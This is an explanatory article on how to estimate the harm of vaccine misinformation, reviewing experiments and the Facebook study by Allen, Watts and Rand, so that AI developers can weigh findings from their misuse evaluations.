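# Measuring the Harm of Health Misinformation and Its Weight in AI Misuse Evaluations

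## The steps from a false health claim to a death, and why AI developers need to measure them

Health misinformation is false or misleading information about disease, medicine or public health. Claims against vaccines are as old as vaccines, and researchers have better data on them than on any other kind. In 2020 the World Health Organization declared a worldwide "infodemic", an epidemic of misinformation alongside COVID-19. Many commentators have since blamed false claims for missed vaccinations, outbreaks and deaths. AI models that write fluent text on request can now produce such claims in large numbers for little money.

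AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Suppose a testing team asks a model for twenty social media posts claiming that the measles vaccine causes infertility, each aimed at a different audience, and the model writes them. The team must then decide whether the finding justifies delaying the release, building a filter, or only adding a line to the published test results. The team can't decide this from the posts alone, because the test didn't cover the later steps that lead to harm. Someone has to publish the posts, people have to see them, some of those people have to change their minds and act on it, and the infection has to reach somebody whom the vaccine would have protected.

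*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) finds the same gap in general practice. The leading AI companies' safety frameworks differ in how they treat persuasion, but they set thresholds for what a model can do and leave the resulting harm unmeasured. A companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), describes capability scores as an imperfect proxy for risk. Both papers argue on practical grounds for estimating harm in numbers, even rough ones. Developers can compare the numbers across dangers that compete for the same safeguards, and experts who disagree can find the exact step on which they disagree. Numerical forecasts are also easier to check. If a forecast has damage rising tenfold and the yearly records show no rise, reviewers know that the forecast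 was wrong, whereas a forecast of "significant" harm fits almost any outcome.

### What the terms mean

Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intention of the person spreading them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, uses a similar definition, partly because motive is hard to prove. What counts as false can change as evidence accumulates, so *Combating Mis- and Dis-information in Public Health Education* (2026), a resolution of the US Society for Public Health Education (SOPHE), ties the judgement to the best evidence available at the time. Some authors, cited in the Taylor & Francis publishing guide *Misinformation vs. disinformation*, use the word only for falsehoods that people spread without meaning to deceive.

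Disinformation means false or misleading claims that someone spreads to deceive. The same post can be disinformation when a paid operator publishes it and misinformation in the broad sense when a worried parent forwards it. The next reader sees the same words either way, so an estimate of harm has to include the spread of a claim by people who believe it as well as by people who mean to deceive.

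Vaccine-sceptical content is a still wider category, covering anything that encourages doubt about a vaccine, including accurate reports that mislead by emphasis. van der Linden and colleagues give the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, a death that US health authorities were investigating. Each part of the headline was true, but readers could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed the doctor, for which there was no evidence at the time. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) treats such material separately from posts that fact-checkers have flagged. The choice of category matters a good deal because a count limited to flagged falsehoods omits the headline.

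A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, how likely the harm is and how large it would be. For the twenty posts, one threat model might describe a supplement seller who wants customers to distrust doctors, and another a government with thousands of fake accounts and an advertising budget. The AI model produces the same posts in both cases, but the likely audience differs enormously.

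A misuse evaluation tests whether, and how much, an AI model would help someone cause harm on purpose. In ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, a summary of the second International AI Safety Report, misuse covers cases in which someone intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm or commit a crime. A chatbot that gives a parent wrong advice by mistake may also do harm, but that is a different problem and calls for different tests.

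Added harm is the harm that occurs with AI minus the harm that would have occurred without it. If a campaigner uses a model to write an article but would otherwise have copied an equally effective one from a website, the added harm is zero, however many people the article misleads.

### The estimate as a product

Multiplying four factors gives an estimate of the deaths that false claims cause:

deaths = people exposed × change in intention per person exposed × share of that change that becomes behaviour × deaths per missed vaccination

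Finally, multiplying this by the proportion that AI adds gives an estimate of added deaths. The table shows the arithmetic with invented numbers.

| Factor | Invented value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10 million | 10 million people |
| Fall in intention per person exposed | 2 percentage points | 200,000 fewer people who intend to vaccinate |
| Share that becomes behaviour | one half | 100,000 missed vaccinations |
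| Deaths per missed vaccination | 1 in 1,000 | 100 deaths |
| Proportion AI adds | 5% | 5 added deaths |

The layout follows ordinary risk analysis. Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate the risk of misuse from the number of people attempting an attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They intend the method to cover harmful manipulation, but they developed it on cyberattacks and do not claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects. False health claims fall somewhere between cyberattacks and those diffuse risks. A campaign against a vaccine causes many small shifts in what people decide, with no single moment of success like a break-in, so the estimate counts people and shifts instead of the attacks a cyber model would count.

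Exposure is the number of times people saw a piece of content, as distinct from how much content someone produced. Social media companies hold this information but seldom release it, so researchers often rely on likes, shares and comments instead. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that these measures mislead because sharing is public, reading is mostly private, and people share a different mix of material from the one they read. View counts also don't show how many people saw the content. A million views could be a million people seeing one post each or ten thousand people seeing a hundred each, and the second audience may contain few people who were still undecided.

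The change in intention is the best measured of the factors. Intention means what people say they will do about vaccination, usually in a survey. Researchers can show a claim to some respondents, withhold it from others, and report the difference in percentage points, where a fall from 80% to 78% is two points. Van der Linden and colleagues separate beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. An effect on belief cannot stand in for an effect on intention, because a claim can change what people believe about an ingredient without changing whether they plan to have the injection.

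Much less is known about how much of that change becomes behaviour. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* describes stated intentions as strong but imperfect predictors of what people do, and *Correcting vaccine misinformation* adds that a range of other factors also affect the outcome. For example, a hesitant parent may still vaccinate a child because the school requires it, while a willing parent may not because the nearest clinic is two hours away. Surveys rarely track whether the vaccination takes place, so estimates of how much a fall in intention reduces uptake (the share of people who get vaccinated) usually rely on an assumed conversion rate.

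Doctors know roughly how often measles kills and how easily it spreads, but the number of deaths per missed vaccination depends on where it happens. A community with enough immune people stops most outbreaks early (herd immunity), while the same missed vaccination in a less protected town may lead to dozens of infections. Timing matters too, since a parent who delays by three months leaves a child at risk for a much shorter period than one who refuses outright.

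The proportion that AI adds is the estimate closest to a guess. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that little data in any field links actual harm to the use of AI systems. AI could increase the number of people exposed, the effect on each of them, or both. These increases would multiply, so 10% more people and a 20% larger effect per person would mean 32% more harm (1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32). But a tenfold rise in the number of posts may not increase exposure by even 10%, because people have limited time to read and machine-written posts may take the place of human-written ones.

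### What would have happened otherwise

Every factor in the product except the head count depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which epidemiologists call the counterfactual. *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) explains that each person has two possible outcomes, one with exposure and one without, and that nobody can ever observe both. Applied to vaccines, this divides a population into four groups: people who would skip the vaccine whether or not they saw the false claim, people who would take it either way, people who would skip it only if they saw the claim, and possibly a few who would skip it only if they did not see the claim. The effect of the claim is the share of people it deters minus the share it provokes into vaccinating. No survey can sort individuals into these groups, so researchers compare whole populations and have to assume that the populations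 were alike to begin with.

People who see false claims about vaccines often already differ from people who don't. This can cause confounding, in which a third factor creates a link between two things by affecting both. For example, distrust of doctors might lead people both to read vaccine-sceptical websites and to avoid vaccines, so the readers would have low uptake even if the websites persuaded nobody. Suzuki illustrates the scale of the problem with an invented population. Applied to vaccines, 39% of the people who saw the claims skip the vaccine, compared with 30% of those who did not. If the exposed group had never seen the claims, 34% of them would still have skipped it. The claims therefore account for five points of the nine-point gap, and existing differences between the groups account for the other four.

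Reverse causation is a different error, in which the supposed effect comes first. A mother who has already decided against a vaccine may look for articles that justify her decision. The data will then show heavy reading together with refusal, just as if the reading had caused the refusal. Budak and colleagues stress that heavy consumers of false or extreme content often seek it out, so reverse causation is a real possibility in most data on online behaviour.

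They apply the same reasoning to whole movements. A 2021 *Forbes* article blamed social media misinformation for falling vaccination rates in the United States and Britain, based on a correlation between social media use and vaccination rates. Opponents of vaccination certainly use social media, but organised opposition to vaccines existed long before it. The causal question is whether the platforms have made the movement larger or more damaging than it would otherwise have been. The question about AI is similarly whether it adds to the harm, since human writers already supply plenty of false claims.

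### Three kinds of evidence

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to see the claim or not. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar in age, politics, trust in doctors and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. Any later difference too large to be due to chance therefore comes from the claim, which rules out confounding and reverse causation. But the setting is artificial, because participants read what the researcher gives them, on one occasion, and usually report an intention minutes later. Researchers also cannot ethically spread a dangerous falsehood through a city to see how many children fall ill.

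A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that exposes some people but not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health interventions*, cite the raising of the school leaving age, which let researchers compare the adult health of pupils who reached that age just before and just after the change. A vaccine equivalent would be a misleading television report that reaches one valley but not the next. Researchers can use such events to measure effects on actual vaccination over months or years, which experiments are worst at measuring.

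The value of these comparisons depends on how people came to be exposed. If a mountain ridge blocked the signal, exposure was nearly as random as in an experiment, but if viewers chose to subscribe to the channel, they may already have differed from people who didn't. Another event, such as the closure of a clinic, may also have happened at the same time. Researchers can check for this by looking at an outcome the report should not have affected, such as attendance at eye tests, or by repeating the analysis with a false date on which nothing happened. An apparent effect in either check suggests that something other than the report may explain the main result. Spillover is harder to deal with. People in the valley that received the signal phone relatives in the valley that didn't, and infections cross the ridge too, so the comparison can make the effect look smaller than it was.

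A correlation is an observed association between two things, without random assignment or an outside event to help separate cause from coincidence. For instance, districts where people post more false claims may have lower uptake. Such data are cheap to collect and cover entire countries, and researchers can adjust statistically for differences they have measured, such as income or education. But unmeasured differences could still explain the association, and the low uptake may have come before the false claims. A correlation can suggest where an effect might exist, but the size of the correlation is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

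### How errors multiply

Moderate uncertainty in each factor can make the estimated number of deaths very uncertain. Suppose the true value of each of the four factors behind the 100 deaths in the table could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to three times it. If all four true values are three times the estimates, the total is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times larger, or 8,100 deaths. If all four are a third of the estimates, the total is 81 times smaller, or a little over one death.

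Four errors are rarely all extreme in the same direction, so 81-fold is the outer limit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues account for this with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from the plausible range of each factor, multiplies the values, repeats this many times and records how widely the products spread. If the errors in the invented example are independent and follow a bell curve on a multiplicative scale, and each threefold range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the 95% range for the product is ninefold either way, from about 11 deaths to 900.

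The errors in these factors may well not be independent. Suppose that most exposure falls on people who had already decided against vaccines. An analyst who overlooks this will overstate both the change in intention and the share of it that becomes behaviour, because there was little left to change. Both errors then run in the same direction, and the range widens back towards 81-fold. The proportion that AI adds is also uncertain. If that figure could be wrong tenfold either way, the outer limit for added deaths becomes 810-fold. Knowing any one of the original four factors exactly would cut that limit to 270-fold, while knowing the AI factor exactly would cut it to 81-fold.

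## Testing in experiments whether exposure changes vaccination intentions

In a typical online experiment on vaccination intentions, researchers might randomly assign 1,000 people to see a post claiming that a vaccine causes infertility and another 1,000 to see a post about baseball. If 74% of the vaccine-post group and 76% of the baseball group then intend to get the vaccine, the measured effect is a fall of two percentage points. But chance alone can make two groups of this size differ by nearly four points, so the result is consistent with anything from a true fall of almost six points to a small rise. To detect a two-point fall four times out of five, researchers would need about 7,300 people in each group, and most experiments on health misinformation are far smaller.

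The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group reads. Schmid, Altay and Scherer (2023), in *The Psychological Impacts and Message Features of Health Misinformation*, reviewed 64 randomised trials, including only those whose comparison group saw either nothing or something unrelated. Other researchers show the comparison group accurate information about the same vaccine, which may raise intentions while the false claim lowers them. For example, if 60% of people intend to vaccinate after reading nothing, 57% after the false claim and 62% after accurate information, the false claim lowers intentions by three points compared with reading nothing and by five compared with accurate information. The five-point figure is right if the false post replaces an accurate one in people's reading, and the three-point figure is right if it replaces something unrelated.

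A poorly matched comparison group can hide an effect. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, by de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a trial on vitamin E as a sham COVID-19 treatment. The comparison group read messages recommending vitamin E for other purposes, so both groups had read something in its favour, and they were willing to pay about the same for it.

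Researchers ask about vaccination intentions in two main ways. Some offer a few answers, such as "definitely" or "leaning towards yes", and count the people who choose each one, giving a result in percentage points. Others ask people to rate their agreement with "I intend to get a COVID-19 vaccine" from 1 to 7 and compare averages. Averages are harder to convert into missed vaccinations because a fall of 0.1 could mean that one person in ten moved down one step, or that one person in sixty went from complete agreement to complete disagreement.

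### The main experiments on COVID-19 vaccines

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) is the experiment that other authors cite most often for a harmful effect. It surveyed 8,001 adults, about half in the UK and half in the US, in September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public. About three-quarters of the participants saw five social media posts containing vaccine misinformation, and the rest saw factual posts. Before and after seeing the posts, participants said whether they would accept a vaccine, answering "definitely", "definitely not", or unsure but leaning towards yes or no. Among people who had first said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the misinformation lowered intent by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US, compared with the factual posts.

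Summaries can omit the last part of that result. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, shorten it to a reduction in intentions of around 6%. van der Linden and colleagues describe a small decline in the number of people who would "definitely" vaccinate, which sounds like a share of everyone. Before seeing any posts, 54.1% of the British participants and 42.5% of the Americans answered "definitely". If the fall is a share of those people only, it comes to about 3.4% of all British participants and 2.7% of all Americans. An analyst estimating harm who multiplied six points by everyone exposed would then overstate the loss from this group roughly twofold.

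Someone who moves from "definitely" to "leaning towards yes" counts towards the six points but may well still get vaccinated. Also, people who start at the top of a scale can only move down, so careless answers the second time would look like a loss of confidence. Comparing the misinformation group with the factual group, whose members also answer carelessly, protects against this error, but a before-and-after comparison of the misinformation group alone would not.

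Four months earlier, Greene and Murphy (2021), in *Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior*, had tested single exposures to invented stories. They recruited participants through an article on the Irish news site TheJournal.ie and analysed the answers of 3,746 people. Each person read four true stories about the pandemic and two invented ones picked at random from a set of four. One invented story linked coffee to milder COVID-19, and another suggested that chilli peppers might help. A third described a leaked report that a drug company was ignoring complications from its COVID-19 vaccine. The last claimed that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the centre of a scandal over Facebook data. For each invented story, the people who did not see it served as the comparison group.

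The app story reduced willingness to download the app by 5%. This is a change in the average rating on a scale from 1 to 7, not the share of participants who changed their minds. De Saint Laurent and colleagues, whose team included Greene and Murphy, report that the vaccine story had no significant effect on vaccination intentions. In the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, van der Linden and colleagues report that what appears to be the same study found a small fall in vaccination intentions and no other effect. The original researchers' account is safer to use.

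Some participants said they remembered the invented events from earlier news. In Nieman Lab's *Does reading fake news actually change people's behavior?* (2021), Greene reports that people with a false memory of the app story were 7% less likely to want the app than people who had read the story but formed no such memory. This is weaker evidence than the 5% figure because participants were randomly assigned to read the story, but not to remember it. People who already distrusted the government with their data may have found the story more familiar.

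De Saint Laurent and colleagues then studied vaccines. In June 2021 they showed three headlines each to 1,269 unvaccinated people in six mainly English-speaking countries. One group's headlines included an invented anti-vaccine one, for example that a former Pfizer employee had died in a suspicious crash just before revealing dangerous side effects. Afterwards, this group's average intention to get vaccinated was 4.99 out of 7, compared with 4.96 in the group that saw only neutral true headlines. The average was 5.01 among people shown invented headlines in favour of vaccination. Neither kind of invented headline made a significant difference.

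The invented headlines may have been unconvincing, so the researchers repeated the test with real news, such as a report that the rate of rare blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine had doubled. These accurate but alarming headlines are vaccine-sceptical content in the sense used earlier, and they did not lower intentions either. In a further experiment with 1,548 people, some participants saw the same invented headline twice, about three days apart. Repetition raised the average accuracy rating of the anti-vaccine headlines from 2.18 to 2.56 out of 5, but it did not lower intentions. Intentions were slightly higher than in the comparison group, although the researchers regard the rise as tiny and possibly unreliable.

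| Experiment | Date | False items seen | Comparison | Vaccination intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loomba and colleagues | September 2020 | Five posts | Factual posts | Down about six points among people who had answered "definitely" |
| Greene and Murphy | May 2020 | Two stories, at most one about a vaccine | People who saw other stories | No significant change |
| De Saint Laurent and colleagues, one exposure | June 2021 | One headline | Neutral true headlines | 4.99 against 4.96 out of 7 |
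| De Saint Laurent and colleagues, two exposures | June and July 2021 | One headline, seen twice | Neutral true headlines | 4.84 against 4.52 out of 7, adjusted for earlier opinions |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears when the results are put on the same scale. Loomba's four-point scale has three steps and a seven-point scale has six, so one step on Loomba's scale equals about two on the other. If 6% of people each moved down one step on Loomba's scale, the average on a seven-point scale would fall by only 0.12. De Saint Laurent's single-exposure experiment had roughly 420 people per group, and their answers varied so widely that the 95% range for the effect runs from a fall of about 0.3 to a rise of about 0.3. That range easily includes an effect as large as Loomba's, which would have taken around 5,000 people per group to detect reliably from simple averages.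 The experiment with repeated headlines is harder to reconcile with Loomba's because its average moved in the opposite direction.

The studies also differ in dose. Loomba's participants saw five pieces of misinformation in one sitting, while de Saint Laurent's saw one piece, either once or twice. Each of the five would account for about 1.2 of the six points if they contributed equally, but they may well not have. Van der Linden and colleagues report that repeating a claim increases belief most during the first few exposures. Five different claims might also persuade people in a way that one repeated claim does not, because they suggest that the vaccine has many separate problems.

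Loomba's comparison group read factual posts about vaccines, which probably made the gap wider than a neutral comparison would have. The studies also used different false material. De Saint Laurent's team wrote new headlines so that earlier exposure couldn't affect the results, and used a pilot study to choose the ones that seemed most likely to affect behaviour. However, a new headline with a stock photograph of a vaccine vial may be less persuasive than a post that has already succeeded on social media. The Facebook headline experiments in the next section cover a much larger range of real material.

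Timing probably matters more than any of this. In September 2020, people were answering a hypothetical question about a product that did not yet exist. By June 2021, the vaccines had been in use for six months and most people had heard a lot about them. De Saint Laurent and colleagues point out that forming an attitude and changing one are different processes, so early false claims may do more damage than later ones. They also excluded everyone who had already had a dose, which left an unusual sample with an average age of 28 that included young people still waiting for a vaccine and people who had decided against it.

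They also suggest a ceiling effect, which occurs when so many people give the highest possible answer that the scale can't register further change. Supporters of vaccination in their comparison group averaged 6.60 out of 7, which left almost no room for a rise but plenty for a fall, so a ceiling only partly explains why no fall appeared. It could hide a small one, because a very firm supporter might become slightly less firm and still choose 7. Opponents averaged about 1.8 and had little room to go lower. People with neutral opinions were the most informative because they could move either way. They averaged 4.40 after the anti-vaccine headline and 4.37 without it, but there were only about 140 of them in each group, so the result still allows a moderate effect in either direction.

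### What the other trials add

Van der Linden and colleagues cite the review by Schmid, Altay and Scherer as finding that misinformation harmed beliefs, attitudes or intentions in 49% of studies. The 49% refers to 40 of 82 evaluations, not studies, because one trial could test several false messages. The evaluations include misinformation about climate change, tobacco and food. An evaluation counted as harmful if any one of the outcomes got worse, so a message that changed what people believed about sunscreen counts the same as one that made them less willing to get a vaccine. In ten of the 40, the harm appeared only under certain conditions or in certain groups, such as current smokers.

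The results for intentions alone are weaker. Schmid, Altay and Scherer found lower intentions to behave healthily in seven (23%) of the 31 evaluations that measured intentions, no significant effect in fifteen, mixed results in six and an effect in the unexpected direction in three. In one trial that found harm, a conspiracy theory reduced American adults' willingness to vaccinate an imaginary child against an imaginary disease. In another, young Chinese adults became less willing to have the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer. In a trial with an unexpected effect, German healthcare workers who read anti-vaccination claims became more likely to recommend some COVID-19 vaccines to patients.

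If misinformation never affected intentions, chance would produce about one significant harmful result in 31 tests. Seven is clearly more than that, so some false claims probably lower some people's intentions. But counting significant results is a poor way to estimate the size of an effect. Most of the evaluations had fewer than 620 participants, too few to detect a conventionally small effect reliably, so many of the fifteen "no effect" results may only mean that the trial was too small. Publication bias works in the other direction, because trials that find nothing are less likely to be published. The review also leaves out Loomba's experiment and others like it, because they compared misinformation only with factual information.

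This evidence supports using a fall in vaccination intention of between zero and two points, after one exposure to a typical false claim, in the estimate of deaths. The two points in the earlier invented example are therefore at the high end. Seeing several false claims about a new vaccine before deciding whether to get it could plausibly have a larger effect.

### Choices that change the answer

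Most experiments measure intentions within minutes of exposure, when a claim is most likely to have an effect. A fall in intentions that disappears by the following week would matter little to somebody whose appointment is a month away. But some effects may grow with time, because people remember a claim but forget the warning that came with it or that the source was unreliable. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect.

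Few researchers have measured how long the effects last, partly because they are ethically obliged to tell participants which stories were false, and after that they can't observe how the effects of an uncorrected claim fade. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, questioned 1,547 of their earlier participants again after a week and found that the small effects on planned behaviour had gone. Because everyone had received a detailed correction at the end of the first session, the finding is reassuring about the ethics of such experiments, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how quickly effects fade outside them.

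Researchers can wait a short time before correcting participants. De Saint Laurent's team, with an ethics committee's approval, left participants in the two-exposure experiment uncorrected for about three days. But they asked about intentions only after showing the headline a second time, so they could not separate the remaining effect of the first exposure from the effect of the second. They could have measured the remaining effect by asking some participants about their intentions when they returned, before showing them anything new.

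Nearly all these experiments also force exposure, since participants read whatever appears on the screen. Outside the laboratory, exposure is very uneven. De Saint Laurent and colleagues cite an analysis of Twitter during the 2016 US election campaign in which 1% of users received 80% of the exposure to fake news. The average effect across the general public may be wrong for that 1%, who may have little confidence in vaccines left to lose or may be unusually easy to persuade. Researchers can test this by first asking participants which items they would choose to read, then assigning the items at random anyway and reporting the effect separately for people who would have chosen the false one. Experiments with AI chatbots, covered in a later section, also force exposure, but use a conversation instead of a headline.

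Participants may also guess the purpose of a study and give the answer they think the researchers want. Loomba's participants were especially likely to do this, because after every post they had to say whether it made them less inclined to accept a vaccine, whether they agreed with it and whether they trusted it. De Saint Laurent and colleagues suspect that these repeated questions contributed to the effect. Participants who assume that university psychologists favour vaccination may instead overstate their willingness to be vaccinated.

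As precautions, De Saint Laurent's team described the study as research on reactions to news, took people's opinions on vaccines from an earlier questionnaire, and placed the vaccine question among others about exercise, screen time and giving to charity. The extra questions also served as a check, because if a headline about vaccine side effects appeared to reduce people's plans to exercise, something other than the headline's content would be affecting the answers. None of the unrelated intentions changed significantly in these experiments.

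### From intention to vaccination

Even a perfect measurement of intentions would not establish how many vaccinations are lost. Suppose 80% of people who intend to get a vaccine do so, and so do 30% of people who don't intend to, because an employer requires it or a relative makes the appointment. Changing one person's mind then lowers their chance of vaccination by 50 percentage points, so a two-point fall in intention lowers uptake by one point. For a childhood vaccine that schools require, the two figures might be 95% and 75%, and the same fall in intention would lower uptake by only 0.4 points.

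The best-known measurement of the gap between intentions and behaviour comes from outside vaccination. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments in which researchers changed people's intentions and then recorded those people's behaviour. Intentions changed by an average of 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

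"One half" is a reasonable starting point, but it could easily be too high for false claims about vaccines. The experiments that Webb and Sheeran combined produced large changes in intention, about twelve times the size of Loomba's effect on the same scale. Some of the programmes may also have changed behaviour directly, for instance by teaching a skill, which would overstate the effect of intentions. The people whom a few posts can sway were probably wavering already. Many of them would have gone unvaccinated anyway, so changing their intentions prevents fewer vaccinations than changing those of firm supporters.

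Schmid, Altay and Scherer found no trials that measured vaccination itself, though such trials would settle the matter. Only two of their 82 evaluations recorded any behaviour, and in both it was a kind of activism. People who saw climate misinformation were less likely to sign an environmental petition, while vaccine misinformation had no effect on whether people wrote a comment in reply. In *Evaluating real-world effects of one-off fake news exposure* (2025), Greene, Brassil and colleagues used a fabricated story about food contamination in a study of 2,397 people and later invited 143 of them to a laboratory to taste the foods. This method measures behaviour rather than stated intentions, at little risk to anyone. But if half of those 143 had read the story, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 percentage points in the share of people who refused a food.

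A vaccine trial would have to detect a much smaller effect. If four in five people normally get the vaccine, detecting a one-percentage-point fall in uptake would take about 25,000 people in each group. The researchers would also have to leave half the participants misinformed until their vaccination appointments had passed, which no ethics committee is likely to approve.

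## Combining persuasive effect with audience size on Facebook

Experiments measure the effect of a single exposure, but a story's total effect also depends on how many people see it. The best-known attempt to combine the two is a May 2024 paper in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They estimated how far 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines lowered vaccination intentions among Facebook's roughly 233 million US users between January and March 2021, the first months of the public rollout. They found that unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories, many of them accurate, lowered intentions by an estimated 46 times as much as the links that fact-checkers had flagged.

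### How the estimate works

The first step was to measure persuasion. In an online experiment, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Both before and after seeing it, they said how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine. According to the vaccine news site VaccineNation, one piece of misinformation lowered intentions to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points on average, within the zero-to-two-point range that the other trials support. A second experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles that had been popular on Facebook.

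Together that makes 18,725 people and 130 headlines, or about 140 people per headline, which is too few to measure the effect of any one headline precisely. The researchers therefore looked for features that the more damaging headlines shared. A separate group of people rated how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which political party it favoured, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the rating of harm or benefit to health consistently predicted a headline's effect on intentions. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but once the researchers took account of how harmful a headline made the vaccine look, neither its truth nor the reputation of the website it came from made a significant difference.

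Allen's team then used such ratings and language-processing software to predict an effect for each of the 13,206 links, according to MIT Sloan's press release *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). At least 99% of those links had never appeared in the experiments, so their predicted effects are right only if the pattern in the 130 tested headlines also holds for the other 13,000.

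The last step was to bring in the audience. Facebook had released viewing figures to academics through a project called Social Science One, covering links that users had shared publicly more than 100 times. The researchers multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of people who saw it, added up the results and divided by the number of US users:

fall in intention per user = sum of (predicted effect of each link × people who saw it) ÷ US users

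The estimate for flagged links can be roughly checked. These links received 8.7 million views and lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Across 233 million users, that is about 117,000 fewer people intending to get vaccinated. Dividing 117,000 by 8.7 million views gives 1.3 percentage points per view, close to the 1.5 points in the first experiment.

### Why the milder stories did more harm

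Flagged links received 8.7 million views, only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of all vaccine links. Unflagged stories that made the vaccine look dangerous received hundreds of millions. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease research centre, reports an estimated fall of 2.28 points per user from unflagged vaccine-sceptical links and 0.05 from flagged ones. Flagged links were still more harmful per view. If a sceptical link did at most 1.3 points of damage per view, the sceptical links must have had at least 400 million views in total to produce the published figure.

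The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after vaccination was the most viewed of all. Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021) recounts that the story, written by the *South Florida Sun Sentinel*, noted from the start that nobody had found a link between the vaccine and the death. Few people on social media click through to an article, so most of the audience probably saw only the headline.

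Reports differ slightly on the size of that audience. MIT Sloan gives 54.9 million views, while Orsi, in *Grey content*, gives 54.9 million users and 67.8 million views, so some people saw the story more than once. On either count, the story reached nearly a quarter of Facebook's US users and had more than six times the views of all the flagged links combined. Even if the headline lowered vaccination intentions by only half a percentage point, about 275,000 fewer of those 54.9 million people would intend to get vaccinated, which is more than twice the estimate for all the flagged links combined.

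### From 5.4 million intentions to 3 million vaccinations

News reports often give the study's result as 3 million people who went unvaccinated. The published effect on intentions is larger, at about 5.4 million people (2.3% of 233 million). Allen explains the difference in the *El País* article *Misleading headlines in mainstream media are more dangerous than outright fake news* (2024). The researchers assumed that uptake changes by 60% as much as intention, which gives 3.2 million, and they rounded this to 3 million. Allen calls the number speculative.

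| Content counted | Fall in intention per user | Fewer people intending to vaccinate | Fewer people vaccinated, at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged links only | 0.05 points | 117,000 | 70,000 |
| Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links only | 2.28 points | 5.3 million | 3.2 million |
| Both | 2.33 points | 5.4 million | 3.3 million |

Allen attributes the 60% to other research. One possible source is *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022), which found the same ratio in a study of pro-vaccine advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Across 2,710 US counties, vaccination was about six points higher where favourable survey answers about vaccines were ten points more common. This is a correlation between counties, and those with more favourable answers may also have had older residents or more clinics. Athey and colleagues say they could not check whether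 people whose answers changed because of an advert went on to get vaccinated at the same rate.

The 0.6 ratio also combines answers to several questions, including whether the vaccine is safe and whether people know where to get it. The question closest to intention asked how likely people were to get vaccinated, and its ratio was only 0.22. Using that ratio would cut the estimate to 1.2 million people. This is probably too low, because the survey grouped people who had already been vaccinated with those who answered "I don't know" and counted both as unfavourable. Residents of a county where nearly everyone was vaccinated could therefore appear unwilling. The general research on intentions and behaviour suggests a ratio of 0.5, which would give 2.7 million.

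No version of the calculation uses vaccination records. The calculation also includes all 233 million users, although some had already received their first dose by the time they saw a given story. Others may have put off their first dose for a month and then gotten it.

Other people have tended to drop the uncertainty when they repeat the number. The MIT Sloan press release gives "as many as" 3 million, and Allen calls it a back-of-the-envelope estimate in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). But the *El País* article gives "at least" 3 million and attributes the number to a commentary by the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden. The effect on intentions changes in a similar way. Walsh, in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, quotes Allen as saying that people who saw the content were 2.3 points less likely "to get vaccinated", but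 the 2.3 points refer to intentions and are an average over all US users, including any who saw none of the stories.

### Which content to count

Counting only flagged links reduces the estimate of missed vaccinations from about 3 million to about 70,000, a factor of 46. No other choice in the calculation changes the estimate nearly as much. For example, replacing the 60% conversion with 22% reduces it by a factor of less than three.

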